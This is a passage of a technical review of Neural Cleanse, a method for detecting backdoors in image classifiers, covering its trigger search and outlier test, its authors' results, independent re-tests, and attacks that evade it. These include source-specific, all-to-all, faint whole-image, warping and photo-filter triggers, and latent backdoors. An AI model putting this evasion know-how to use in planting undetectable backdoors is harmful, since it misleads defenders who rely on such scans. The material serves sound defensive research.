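# Neural Cleanse and the attacks and re-tests that showed its limits

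## How Neural Cleanse works and the limits its authors measured

Neural Cleanse is a method for checking whether an image classifier has a backdoor. An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of labels, such as kinds of traffic sign or the names of people. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a trigger, such as a small sticker. The target label is the one the attacker wants those inputs to receive. Wang, Yao and colleagues presented *Neural Cleanse* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2019. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count it among the seminal papers on defence in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, a review of the field written at the end of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors.

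The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They trained a detector of US traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on it. The detector misread roughly 90% of the marked stop signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

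Neural Cleanse looks for source-agnostic backdoors, which work on inputs of every class. In the conference slides of Wang and colleagues, one sticker makes the model classify a stop sign, a yield sign and a do-not-enter sign all as "speed limit". A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target label. In an adversarial example, by contrast, someone alters one particular image to fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

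Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has received a trained model from someone else, such as a contractor or a download site. The defender has a set of correctly labelled clean images and enough computing power to run and modify the network, but doesn't have the images the attacker used to plant any backdoor and doesn't know whether the model contains one.

### Searching for a trigger

Suppose a sticker sends every sign to "speed limit". Then turning all the defender's images into "speed limit" takes no more change than the sticker itself makes. Turning them all into "yield", for which nobody planted a shortcut, means overcoming the real visual differences between signs, and that ought to take a much larger change. Wang and colleagues write this as

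$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

where $\delta_{\forall \to t}$ is the smallest change that sends every input to the target label $t$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the attacker's trigger. The left half is true by definition if the trigger works on everything. The right half is a bet on how attackers behave: they will keep the trigger small, the argument goes, because they want it to escape notice.

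To measure these changes, the method needs a general way to stamp a pattern onto an image. For each pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and each colour channel $c$, the stamped image is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $\Delta$ is the pattern, a grid of colours the same size as the image. The mask $m$ is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the pattern shows through. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel with the pattern, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 0.3 mixes 30% pattern with 70% original. Earlier attacks used only 0 and 1. Neural Cleanse allows values in between so that an optimiser can adjust the mask in small steps that each improve a score.

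That score has two parts:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

$A$ is the stamping operation above, $f$ is the classifier, $X$ is the set of clean images and $y_t$ is the label under examination. The classification loss $\ell$ is low when the model assigns the stamped images to $y_t$. The term $|m|$ is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values, so a solid 4×4 square has size 16. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search penalises large masks. Raising it makes the optimiser find smaller patterns, which may work less reliably. Neural Cleanse adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to the label. Trigger inversion means using optimisation to search for a pattern that forces a given label, in order to expose a backdoor.

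Because the search adjusts $\lambda$ until the pattern works, it ends with a working pattern for every label, backdoored or not. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which proposes a rival detector for models built on the image-and-text model CLIP, reports that the recovered triggers had success rates above 99% for the target label. These rates differed from those for the other labels by less than one percentage point, in both clean and backdoored models. A pattern's success rate therefore doesn't help identify a backdoor, so only its size can count as evidence.

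The search runs once for each label. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, this took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours on one graphics card. A full scan of the largest models that Wang and colleagues examined could take 17 days. The ranking of labels by trigger size settles after about ten steps of optimisation, so they stopped early, finished the search only for the 100 labels with the smallest triggers, and added 100 random labels to estimate the normal spread of sizes. This reduced the scan of the face-recognition model from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

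### Deciding when a trigger is too small

The defender now has one size per label and must decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse uses the anomaly index:

$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where $s_i$ is the recovered size for label $i$. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances between the sizes and their own median. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes it approximate the standard deviation, as the textbook chapter *Robust summaries* explains. If the sizes follow a normal curve, an index above 2 means a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier, and the method counts a label as backdoored when its index passes 2 on the small side. Unusually large triggers don't matter.

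Take an invented model with ten labels and recovered sizes of 12, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 87.5. The distances from it, in order, are 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 7.5, 12.5, 12.5, 17.5, 17.5, 22.5 and 75.5, so the MAD is 12.5, and multiplying by 1.4826 gives about 18.5. The smallest size lies 75.5 below the median, so its index is 75.5 / 18.5, or about 4.1, and the method flags it. (The ordinary mean and standard deviation would give only about 2.5, since the outlier drags both of them towards itself.)

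If the recovered trigger size were 60 instead of 12, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the distance would shrink to 27.5 and the index to about 1.5. Neural Cleanse would miss the backdoor, though the backdoor may work exactly as well as before. In this model, any trigger with a recovered size above about 50 would escape detection.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four themselves, using as the trigger a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the inventors of a different attack, which designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons. Sizes in the table are L1 norms of the mask.

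| Model | Labels | Image size | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 28×28 | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 32×32 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 55×47 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 224×224 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 224×224 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 224×224 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

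All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean versions all stayed below 2. The result held when the authors ran the search on half of the test images instead of the training set. The two Trojan models share one clean original, so there were only five clean models, far too few to estimate the method's false alarm rate.

The table also shows that the search recovers a working trigger, but not necessarily the attacker's. In the four models with white squares, the recovered trigger was in the correct corner and looked roughly like the planted one. In the two Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was less than a sixth of the planted trigger's size. This helps detection because a smaller recovered trigger stands out more.

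The method was less precise at identifying the target label. It always flagged the true one, but it also flagged 23 clean labels in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. The authors reply that inputs are easier to force into those labels than into the rest, so the warning is useful, and that repairing them lowers accuracy by less than 1%. That is a fair answer for repair, but a defender who wants to know which label the attacker chose in YouTube Face still has 24 candidates. The 23 false flags are not surprising, because if trigger sizes followed a normal curve, about 2.3% of clean labels, or 29 out of 1,283, would be small enough to be flagged. It is odder that the clean YouTube Face model had none, which suggests that the normal curve describes trigger sizes poorly. The authors themselves note that the distribution is lopsided.

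To remove a backdoor, Neural Cleanse briefly retrained each model on clean images, adding the recovered trigger to a fifth of them but keeping their correct labels. Attack success fell from over 97% to 6.7% or less, and accuracy dropped by at most 3.6 percentage points.

### The authors' own stress tests

Wang and colleagues then tried five ways of making the backdoor harder to find. Complicated patterns made little difference. Neural Cleanse detected squares of randomly coloured pixels in all four models tested with them, and it also detected triangles and checkerboards on the traffic signs.

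Trigger size mattered much more. On the 32×32 traffic signs, the authors enlarged the white square from 4×4 to 16×16. Once it grew beyond 14×14, about a fifth of the image, its recovered size was similar to those of the clean labels and the index fell below 2. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image on MNIST but 39% on YouTube Face, a difference the authors attribute to the number of labels. When there are more labels, forcing every image into a clean one takes a larger pattern, so a large trigger is still small by comparison. Neural Cleanse therefore has no fixed trigger size at which it stops working, which matters for the later independent tests of trigger size. The authors note that people can spot a large trigger more easily, but concede that an attacker may find ways to make one inconspicuous.

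Neural Cleanse also tested models with separate backdoors for several labels. Each additional backdoor weakens the outlier test because it makes small trigger sizes less unusual. If five of the ten invented labels had sizes of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, the median would drop to 55, the scaled MAD would rise to about 60, and the index of the smallest would be 0.7. In practice, detection failed well before half the labels had backdoors. On the traffic signs, it failed once more than 8 of the 43 labels had them, which is under a fifth and well within the paper's stated assumption that most labels are clean. The limits were 3 of 10 labels on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face.

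Trigger inversion still worked in these models. It recovered the correct trigger for every backdoored label, and a person could have recognised the recovered patterns. When all 43 traffic-sign labels had backdoors, repairing every label without waiting for detection reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. The comparison between labels fails in this case, and it is also the reason the index can never reach 2 in a model with only two classes.

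Neural Cleanse also has trouble when several triggers lead to the same label. The authors placed white squares in nine different positions on traffic signs, and each square triggered the same target label with a success rate above 90%. One run found and repaired only one of the nine triggers, leaving others still working. It took three rounds of search and repair to bring all nine success rates below 5%. Seven years later, Reese and colleagues still list multiple triggers for one label among the cases where trigger inversion struggles.

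The last test concerned source-specific backdoors, which work only on inputs from chosen classes. A search for one pattern that works on images of every class may miss these backdoors, because no small pattern does so. Wang and colleagues instead propose searching each pair of source and target labels separately and looking for outliers among the pairs. This worked on the one pair of MNIST digits they tried. YouTube Face, however, has about 1.6 million such pairs, and at 14.6 seconds each, searching them all would take one graphics card about nine months. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could greatly reduce this time, but leave the evaluation to future work.

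### What the method takes for granted

Most of these failures come from specific parts of the method. The penalty $\lambda|m|$ and the one-sided threshold help only if the trigger is small compared with the patterns that clean labels require. The method also requires a pattern to send more than 99% of clean images, whatever their class, to the target label, which makes sense only if the backdoor works on every class. The median represents a clean label only if most labels are clean, and an all-to-all backdoor, which sends each class to a different wrong class, leaves no label clean. Gu and colleagues had already built an all-to-all backdoor for handwritten digits in 2017.

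The stamping formula also assumes that the trigger consists of the same pixels in the same place in every image, because it uses a single mask $m$ and a single pattern $\Delta$. None of the five tests broke this assumption, since the random colours, the large squares and the nine positions all involved fixed patches. The formula cannot exactly represent a trigger whose pixels change from one image to the next, or one that alters the style of the whole picture. For such triggers, the optimiser can at best find a fixed patch that happens to activate the same backdoor.

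## Independent re-tests on the triggers it was built to find

A fairer test of Neural Cleanse uses a trigger that its stamping formula can represent, such as a fixed patch in a fixed place, with a source-agnostic backdoor and a single target label. Several groups ran such tests between 2019 and 2022 and found far more misses than Wang and colleagues had. Some of these groups were presenting rival detectors, and their results don't always agree, so the details of each test matter.

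### Changing the patch's shape, place and size

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, trained 20 backdoored models and one clean model on each of two datasets, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and a 50-class subset of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs). The trigger was either a plain square or the Firefox logo, placed in one of two corners at one of five sizes. The sizes ranged from 3.5% to 19% of a traffic-sign image and from 0.8% to 20% of an ImageNet image.

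On the traffic signs, Neural Cleanse flagged the right label in 5 of the 20 backdoored models. It flagged only a wrong label in one, missed the backdoor in the other 14, and wrongly flagged the clean model. On ImageNet, it caught 2 backdoors and missed 18, but passed the clean model.

Large triggers don't explain these failures. Neural Cleanse missed all eight ImageNet triggers that covered less than 4% of the image, and the only two it caught were larger. On the traffic signs, it missed the white square in the bottom right corner at every size from 6×6 to 14×14, although Wang and colleagues had detected white squares up to 14×14 on the same dataset. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) nevertheless states without qualification that Neural Cleanse cannot handle triggers of varied size, shape and location.

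A closer look at the recovered triggers helps here. Guo and colleagues compared each recovered mask $M$ with the mask $M_t$ of the planted trigger. Precision is the share of the recovered mask that lies on the planted trigger. Recall is the share of the planted trigger that the recovered mask covers. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, and 1 is a perfect match. For the 8×8 white square in the bottom right corner, Neural Cleanse scored 0.578 and TABOR 0.966. Precision and recall both count the same overlap, so dividing one by the other gives the size of the recovered mask:

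$$|M| = |M_t| \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For the 6×6 square in that corner, Neural Cleanse had a recall of 0.750 and a precision of 0.186, so the recovered size was 36 × 0.750 / 0.186, or about 145. The planted square is itself a working pattern of size 36, so it is odd that the search ended on one four times as large. Of the ten white squares on traffic signs, Neural Cleanse caught one, with a recovered size of about 49, and missed nine, with recovered sizes from 64 to 145. In the 6×6 case at least, the attacker kept the trigger small, but the search failed to find it.

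Guo and colleagues blame the search problem. Many patterns can fool a network, and the optimiser may settle on one unrelated to the planted trigger. But a badly set size penalty would produce the same symptom. The inventors of Neural Cleanse say they have noticed several cases in which incorrect configuration led to poor detection and repair, though they don't say whose tests they mean. They offer to help anyone whose results fall far short of theirs. Guo and colleagues tried four values of the penalty weight on one traffic-sign model and saw almost no difference, which is weak evidence either way. The conflict with the 2019 results remains unexplained.

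TABOR keeps the same basic search but adds penalties for masks that are too large, masks whose pixels are scattered, patterns that cover the object in the picture, and patterns that contain pixels the classifier doesn't need. To penalise covering the object, TABOR blanks out the patch and checks whether the model still recognises the original class. It then replaces the L1 norm with a score that combines size, scatter and how well the pattern passes these checks.

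The TABOR paper restricts its method to triggers that are geometric shapes or common symbols in the corners of images, on the grounds that a trigger in the middle might hide something a person needs to see. Every trigger in its test fits that description. The test is therefore fair to Neural Cleanse, whose assumptions also allow such triggers, but it favors TABOR, which has the expected position built into its search.

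### Is the search at fault, or the size comparison?

The conference version, *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), extends the test to five datasets with 20 backdoored models each. It also adds a hybrid that keeps the triggers Neural Cleanse recovered and changes only the score used to pick out the suspicious one. The new score depends on how much of the mask a pruning step can remove and how often the trigger works. A planted trigger should lose little of its mask to pruning and work nearly every time.

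| Dataset | Right label flagged | Only wrong labels flagged | Missed | Right label flagged with the new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 5 | 1 | 14 | 11 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 2 | 0 | 18 | 15 |
| LFW (faces) | 16 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| YouTube Face | 15 | 2 | 3 | 18 |

Neural Cleanse caught 54 of the 100 backdoors, and the hybrid caught 82. On ImageNet, changing only the score raised the number caught from 2 to 15, so the main fault there was judging triggers by their size. On traffic signs, the hybrid still missed 9 of 20, which is consistent with the oversized masks described above. The results for digits and faces are much closer to the original paper's, so the ImageNet results alone understate how well Neural Cleanse did overall.

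Repair also fails when Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor. After detection and repair, the average attack success rate was still 75.5% on traffic signs and 89.6% on ImageNet. The method had failed to identify the right label in 75% of the traffic-sign models and 90% of the ImageNet models, so these averages are about what one would expect if repair worked when detection succeeded and left the other backdoors intact.

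The two versions differ on false alarms. In the 2019 results, Neural Cleanse does not flag the clean ImageNet model, but Guo and colleagues write in 2020 that it misjudged the clean models for both GTSRB and ImageNet. Both versions include only one clean model per dataset, which is too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

### Fewer images and larger patches

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison. Their detector, Artificial Brain Stimulation, changes the activity of one neuron at a time and looks for one that pushes every image towards the same label. They tested it and Neural Cleanse on seven combinations of dataset and network design, using the traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Not counting those with photo-filter triggers, each combination had 17 backdoored models, 15 with coloured patches and two with a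 faint pattern added to the image. Most triggers covered about 6% of the image. Because the result of Neural Cleanse depends on its random starting point, they ran it five times and averaged the results. They counted a detection whenever the flagged labels included the right one.

With the full training set, Neural Cleanse detected 60% to 78% of the backdoors, depending on the combination. With only one clean image per label, it detected 7% to 33%. When there are so few images, the search can easily find a small pattern that sends them all to a clean label, so the planted trigger no longer stands out for its small size. Wang and colleagues used far more than one image per label, so the full-data results are the fairer measure of the method.

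ABS's own figures in the same comparison, 98% to 100%, are the average share of images that its recovered triggers misdirected, not the share of backdoored models it identified. The gap between the methods may be large, but we can't determine its size from these figures.

The configuration of Neural Cleanse is less of a worry here than in TABOR. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse used the full training set to detect a backdoored traffic-sign model that Wang and colleagues had released. Liu and colleagues also tried other settings, but only with one image per label. On one network design, VGG, the best setting raised detection from 27% to 60%, but it also raised the share of clean models wrongly flagged from zero to 28%. The paper doesn't report trying other settings with the full training set, where better ones might have helped more.

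Liu and colleagues then varied the trigger's size on VGG models trained on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none of the larger ones. The detection rate for 6% triggers is uncertain, because the paper also gives 60% for VGG models in its main comparison and 67% in a general statement about CIFAR-10. The rate falls so steeply with trigger size that it could easily differ between batches of models, but the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

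They describe their results as consistent with those of Wang and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues had detected triggers of up to 18% of the image on MNIST. The number of labels can't explain the gap, since both datasets have ten. A more likely reason is that small photographs contain compact features, such as a wing or an antler, so a fairly small patch can push an image into a clean class. Handwritten digits have fewer such features. ABS's low figures also conflict with TABOR's, which are less favorable to Neural Cleanse. In ABS's tests, Neural Cleanse caught every patch of up to 4% of the image, but in TABOR's it missed three of the four 6×6 triggers on traffic signs, which cover 3.5%.

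### Real features that look like triggers

The score that Neural Cleanse minimises does not depend on whether somebody planted the pattern. Liu and colleagues ran the search on a CIFAR-10 model in which a yellow rectangle makes any image an "airplane". From about 60% of random starting points, the search for that label found something close to the rectangle, and from the rest it found a shape that looked like an aeroplane's wing. Wings are a real feature of aeroplanes, so stamping one on other images also makes the model label them "airplane". But the wing may need about as many pixels as a pattern for a clean label, in which case the defender misses the backdoor even though the search found a valid solution.

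The same thing can cause a false alarm on a clean label. In the same model, the search for "deer" produced a pattern resembling an antler. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and some models rely on them so heavily that adding an antler shape can make them classify other animals and vehicles as deer. If that pattern is much smaller than the patterns for the other labels, the outlier test flags "deer". The model then has a natural backdoor, a weakness that someone could exploit but that the model learned from clean data.

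ABS isn't immune either. In some clean CIFAR-10 models it recovered patterns, again resembling antlers, that misdirected up to 80% of the images.

Guo and colleagues found several kinds of misleading pattern on traffic signs. Some were scattered specks, some were very large, and others were compact and looked just like planted patches, except that they covered the sign itself. Some of these patterns changed the model's answer when stamped on clean images. TABOR's penalties exclude many of them, but an antler-like patch in a corner could satisfy every penalty.

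Small samples make it hard to establish how often this produces false alarms. In ABS's tests on CIFAR-10, with one image per label and default settings, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 15% of the clean models for each of two network designs and none for the third. Each figure comes from about 20 clean models, and having so few images makes misleading patterns easier to find.

### Models with two labels

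One failure needs no experiment. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, prove that Neural Cleanse can never flag a model with two labels, such as one that sorts medical scans into healthy and diseased. Call the recovered sizes $t_1$ and $t_2$, with $t_1 < t_2$. Their median is the midpoint, $(t_1+t_2)/2$. Both sizes lie at the same distance from it, $(t_2-t_1)/2$, so the median absolute deviation is also $(t_2-t_1)/2$. The anomaly index of the smaller size is therefore

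$$\frac{(t_2-t_1)/2}{1.4826 \times (t_2-t_1)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67$$

The sizes of the two patterns cancel out of the index. A one-pixel trigger and a thousand-pixel clean pattern give the same index as a 99-pixel trigger and a 100-pixel clean pattern, and that index is far below the threshold of 2.

The proof does not extend to three labels, where the index can pass 2. Suppose the sizes are $a < b < c$ and the backdoored label has size $a$. By the same arithmetic, the index passes 2 only if the gap between $a$ and $b$ is at least about three times the gap between $b$ and $c$. Sizes of 10, 80 and 100 give an index of 2.4, but 10, 80 and 110 give 1.6. With so few labels, detection depends heavily on whether the clean labels happen to have similar sizes.

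### Deeper networks

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether Neural Cleanse works on deep networks, using the code its inventors released. They trained a clean and a backdoored version of each of four network designs, with 19 to 152 layers, on both CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. The triggers were a white square and a white triangle, each covering 3.5% of the image, and every attack succeeded more than 99% of the time.

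Neural Cleanse judged both the clean and the backdoored model correctly in only one of the eight pairs, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. In two of the traffic-sign pairs it flagged both models, and in the remaining five pairs it flagged neither. As the networks grew deeper, the patterns it recovered for the target label looked less like the trigger and more like the target class. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deep networks respond to more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to recover.

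Neural Cleanse clearly missed these backdoors, but it is doubtful that network depth explains why. Each pair had only one backdoored model, and the 19-layer network already produced a false alarm on traffic signs. When Liu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse with full data, it detected 73% of backdoors on CIFAR-10 in both the 32-layer and 110-layer versions of the same design.

Guo and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse found the right label in two deeper networks, but that result is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. They reused an 8×8 square and a 40×40 logo, which their main results list as missed in shallower networks, yet they call the deep and shallow results consistent.

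Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found the reverse pattern, with Neural Cleanse succeeding on larger models but often failing to detect attacks on smaller ones. This isn't a direct refutation, because size is not the same as depth and their attacks included triggers other than fixed patches. Still, it means that a network's depth alone isn't a safe basis for predicting whether Neural Cleanse will work.

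Qiu and colleagues ran similar checks on two rival detectors, MNTD and ABS. MNTD trains a separate classifier on thousands of example models to tell backdoored models from clean ones. When the researchers set its decision threshold from the training models, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. ABS missed backdoors with attack success rates above 99% when 11% of the training images contained the trigger, and the researchers could match its published scores only by raising that share to 50%. They judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three.

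## Attacks that break the assumption of one small fixed trigger

Most of the backdoors in those re-tests fitted the assumptions of Neural Cleanse, but an attacker can break them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) notes that a defence usually works well only under a specific threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's abilities and goals. An attacker can limit the backdoor to some classes, enlarge the trigger, or use a trigger that the stamping formula can't express.

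### Backdoors that work on only one class

A source-specific backdoor might make a model read stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, but still classify every other sign with the same sticker normally. Since the sticker doesn't work on the other signs, the optimiser has to find a pattern that overcomes their real differences from a speed-limit sign, and that pattern is about as large as one for a label with no backdoor.

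In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) tested such backdoors on the German traffic signs with four inconspicuous triggers. One hides a short text in the least significant bits of the pixel values. The other three are computed patterns, each with a limit on the overall size of the change ($L_2$), the number of values changed ($L_0$) or the largest single change ($L_\infty$). The table gives the labels that Neural Cleanse flagged when the backdoor worked on every class and when it worked on class 4 only. The last column gives the highest anomaly index when each of the 43 labels had its own trigger.

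| Trigger | Every class to label 28 | Only class 4 to label 7 | Highest index, all 43 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 square | 28, 12, 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Hidden text | not tested | 1, 2, 0 | 1.37 |
| $L_2$ pattern | 28 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.80 |
| $L_0$ pattern | 0, 28 | 0, 1 | 1.22 |
| $L_\infty$ pattern | 11, 28 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.57 |

The backdoors limited to class 4 had attack success rates of 94% to 97%, and Neural Cleanse never flagged their real target, label 7. It did flag other labels in all four models, so a defender who rejects any flagged model would have rejected them. But those alarms may have been luck, because labels 0 and 2 were also false flags in the first column. This suggests that they are easy to reach on this dataset with or without a backdoor. Li and colleagues don't report results for a clean model, so the question stays open. They also used their own rewrite of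 Neural Cleanse and tested only one model per entry, so the results can't be read as detection rates.

### Does scanning pairs of labels help?

Wang and colleagues had proposed searching each pair of source and target labels separately. This solves the search problem for a small fixed patch, because a search restricted to images of class 4 only has to find a pattern that sends those images to label 7, and the planted trigger does that.

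The comparison between sizes gets harder, though. Any pattern that sends every class to label $t$ also sends class $s$ there, so for every pair

$$\delta_{s \to t} \le \delta_{\forall \to t}$$

where $\delta_{s \to t}$ is the smallest change that sends images of class $s$ to label $t$. The patterns for clean pairs are therefore no larger than those for clean labels, and they may be far smaller when two signs differ only in a digit. The planted trigger stays the same size, so it stands out less. Each search also has fewer images to work with, and in the tests by Liu and colleagues, having few images made small accidental patterns easier to find.

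The number of comparisons is also a problem. With 43 labels there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 pairs. If the sizes of clean patterns followed a normal curve, about 41 clean pairs would have patterns small enough to be flagged. Scanning pairs can find a source-specific patch, but it's doubtful that a defender could distinguish it from the false alarms. Wang and colleagues tried only one pair of digits, so their result is little evidence on this question.

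### A backdoor for every label

An all-to-all backdoor leaves no clean label for comparison. It also makes the search fail, because each label is the target for images of only one class. Scanning pairs of source and target labels helps here, because only 43 of the 1,806 pairs in the traffic-sign dataset would have a backdoor. The median pair would then be clean, so the outlier test would at least have a sensible baseline.

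For the test in the last column of the table, Li and colleagues gave each of the 43 labels a separate trigger that worked on images of every class. Every label then has a small pattern, and only the comparison between labels fails, as Wang and colleagues had already found with more than eight backdoored labels on this dataset. Neural Cleanse flagged nothing. The average attack success rate was 91.0% for the hidden text and 99.8% for the $L_2$ pattern. The rates given for the other two triggers are identical to those from the single-label test, which looks like a copying error.

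### Faint patterns over the whole image

A trigger can also cover the whole picture while being too faint for a person to notice, but that alone doesn't guarantee that it evades Neural Cleanse. The first column of the table shows that Neural Cleanse flagged the right label for all three computed patterns when they worked on every class, where their attack success rates were 92% to 99%. The patterns it recovered for the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ triggers looked very different from the planted ones, so it apparently found smaller substitutes that activated the same backdoors.

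*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger pattern that makes neighbouring pixels alternately a little brighter and a little darker. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and by at most 16 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attack success rate was 95.72% on CIFAR-10 and 83.76% on the ImageNet subset. Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor on either dataset, with anomaly indices of 0.96 and 1.12, far below the threshold of 2.

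Yang and colleagues explain that the L1 penalty favours patterns concentrated in a few pixels. A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, and take a mid-grey pixel with a value of 0.5. To move it by $\alpha$ towards black or white, the stamping formula needs a mask value of $\alpha / 0.5$, or $2\alpha$. For a picture with $n$ pixels, the size of the whole mask is then

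$$|m| \approx 2\alpha n$$

On CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ is 10/255 and $n$ is 1,024, which gives a size of about 80, the same as a solid patch covering 7.8% of the image. Liu and colleagues had found that Neural Cleanse detected no patch above 6% on this dataset. On the ImageNet subset, the equivalent patch covers 12.5%. A pattern that people can hardly see is therefore a large trigger by Neural Cleanse's measure.

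The search also requires 99% attack success, which Checkerboard doesn't reach at its normal strength on either dataset, so even the planted trigger isn't an acceptable solution. At one and a half times the strength, attack success on CIFAR-10 rises to 99.76%, but the equivalent patch grows to 11.8% of the image. On the ImageNet subset, success is still only 98.14% at that strength.

These are the sizes needed to copy the planted pattern, but the optimiser may find a smaller substitute, as it seems to have done in the models of Li and colleagues. The dataset may also explain part of the difference between the two results. On the traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could detect solid squares covering almost a fifth of the image, so a substitute of moderate size could still be detected there.

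Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, hide faint triggers in separate colour channels. In one version, a trigger in the red, green or blue channel leads to a different target label, with average success rates of 93% to 95% on CIFAR-10. They report that the attack withstands Neural Cleanse. The stamping formula fits such triggers poorly because it uses one mask for all three channels, so it can't change a pixel's red value without changing its green and blue values. But this version also has three target labels out of ten, the most that Wang and colleagues could detect in their ten-label model, so the colour channels may not be the main reason for the failure.

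### Triggers that move or change with the image

In principle, a search for one fixed mask can still find a trigger that works anywhere in the picture. If a patch works in every position, it also works in the bottom right corner of every image, and there it is a small fixed pattern. Liu and colleagues saw this with their own detector, ABS, which sometimes recovered a trigger in a different place from the planted one because the model responded to the trigger wherever it was. Moving triggers are a bigger problem for repair, since removing the backdoor for one position may leave it working in others, as with the nine white squares of Wang and colleagues.

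Input-specific triggers are harder to detect. If the pattern made for one photograph doesn't activate the backdoor on another, a fixed patch can activate it only by accident, and that patch may not be small.

WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) slightly warps the image, so each pixel takes its new value from a nearby place in the same image. The stamping formula can only mix a pixel with a fixed colour, so it can't reproduce even a tiny warp exactly, however large the mask.

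Photo filters are a feature-space trigger, meaning a style or transformation activates the backdoor and the exact pixel changes depend on the picture. Liu and colleagues used two Instagram filters. Nashville makes a photograph yellowish and raises its contrast. Gotham turns it black and white with high contrast and a bluish tint. Models with these backdoors misclassified about 99% of filtered images as the target label and were no less accurate on ordinary ones.

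The stamping formula can't express either filter, because it multiplies each original pixel value by $1-m$, a number between 0 and 1, and then adds the same amount in every image. Stamping two images therefore never increases the difference between them at any pixel, whereas a filter that raises contrast increases many such differences. Gotham also computes each new colour value from all three old ones, while the formula handles each channel separately.

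With the full training set, Neural Cleanse caught 17% to 33% of filter backdoors across seven combinations of dataset and network design, compared with 60% to 78% of backdoors that used patches or faint patterns. Each combination had only six filter models, but the gap appears in all seven.

More clean images helped little with filter backdoors. Neural Cleanse caught 17% of them in every combination with one clean image per label, and the full training set at best doubled that rate. More images had made a far larger difference for the patches and faint patterns. This is consistent with the main obstacle for filters being the formula rather than a shortage of data.

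ABS can search for a transformation of the whole image as well as for a patch. For filter attacks, the triggers it recovers have average success rates of 97% to 100%. According to Xue and colleagues, a later attack by Cheng and colleagues generates its trigger with a CycleGAN, a network that translates pictures from one style to another, instead of using a ready-made filter. A defender therefore can't simply try a list of well-known filters.

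### Backdoors that wait for retraining

Unlike the attacks described so far, a latent backdoor is inactive in the model that the defender examines. Yao, Li and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on Neural Cleanse, introduced it in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019). It exploits transfer learning, in which a user adapts a large pretrained "teacher" model to a new task with a small amount of data. To produce the resulting "student" model, the user retrains only the last few layers and leaves the rest unchanged.

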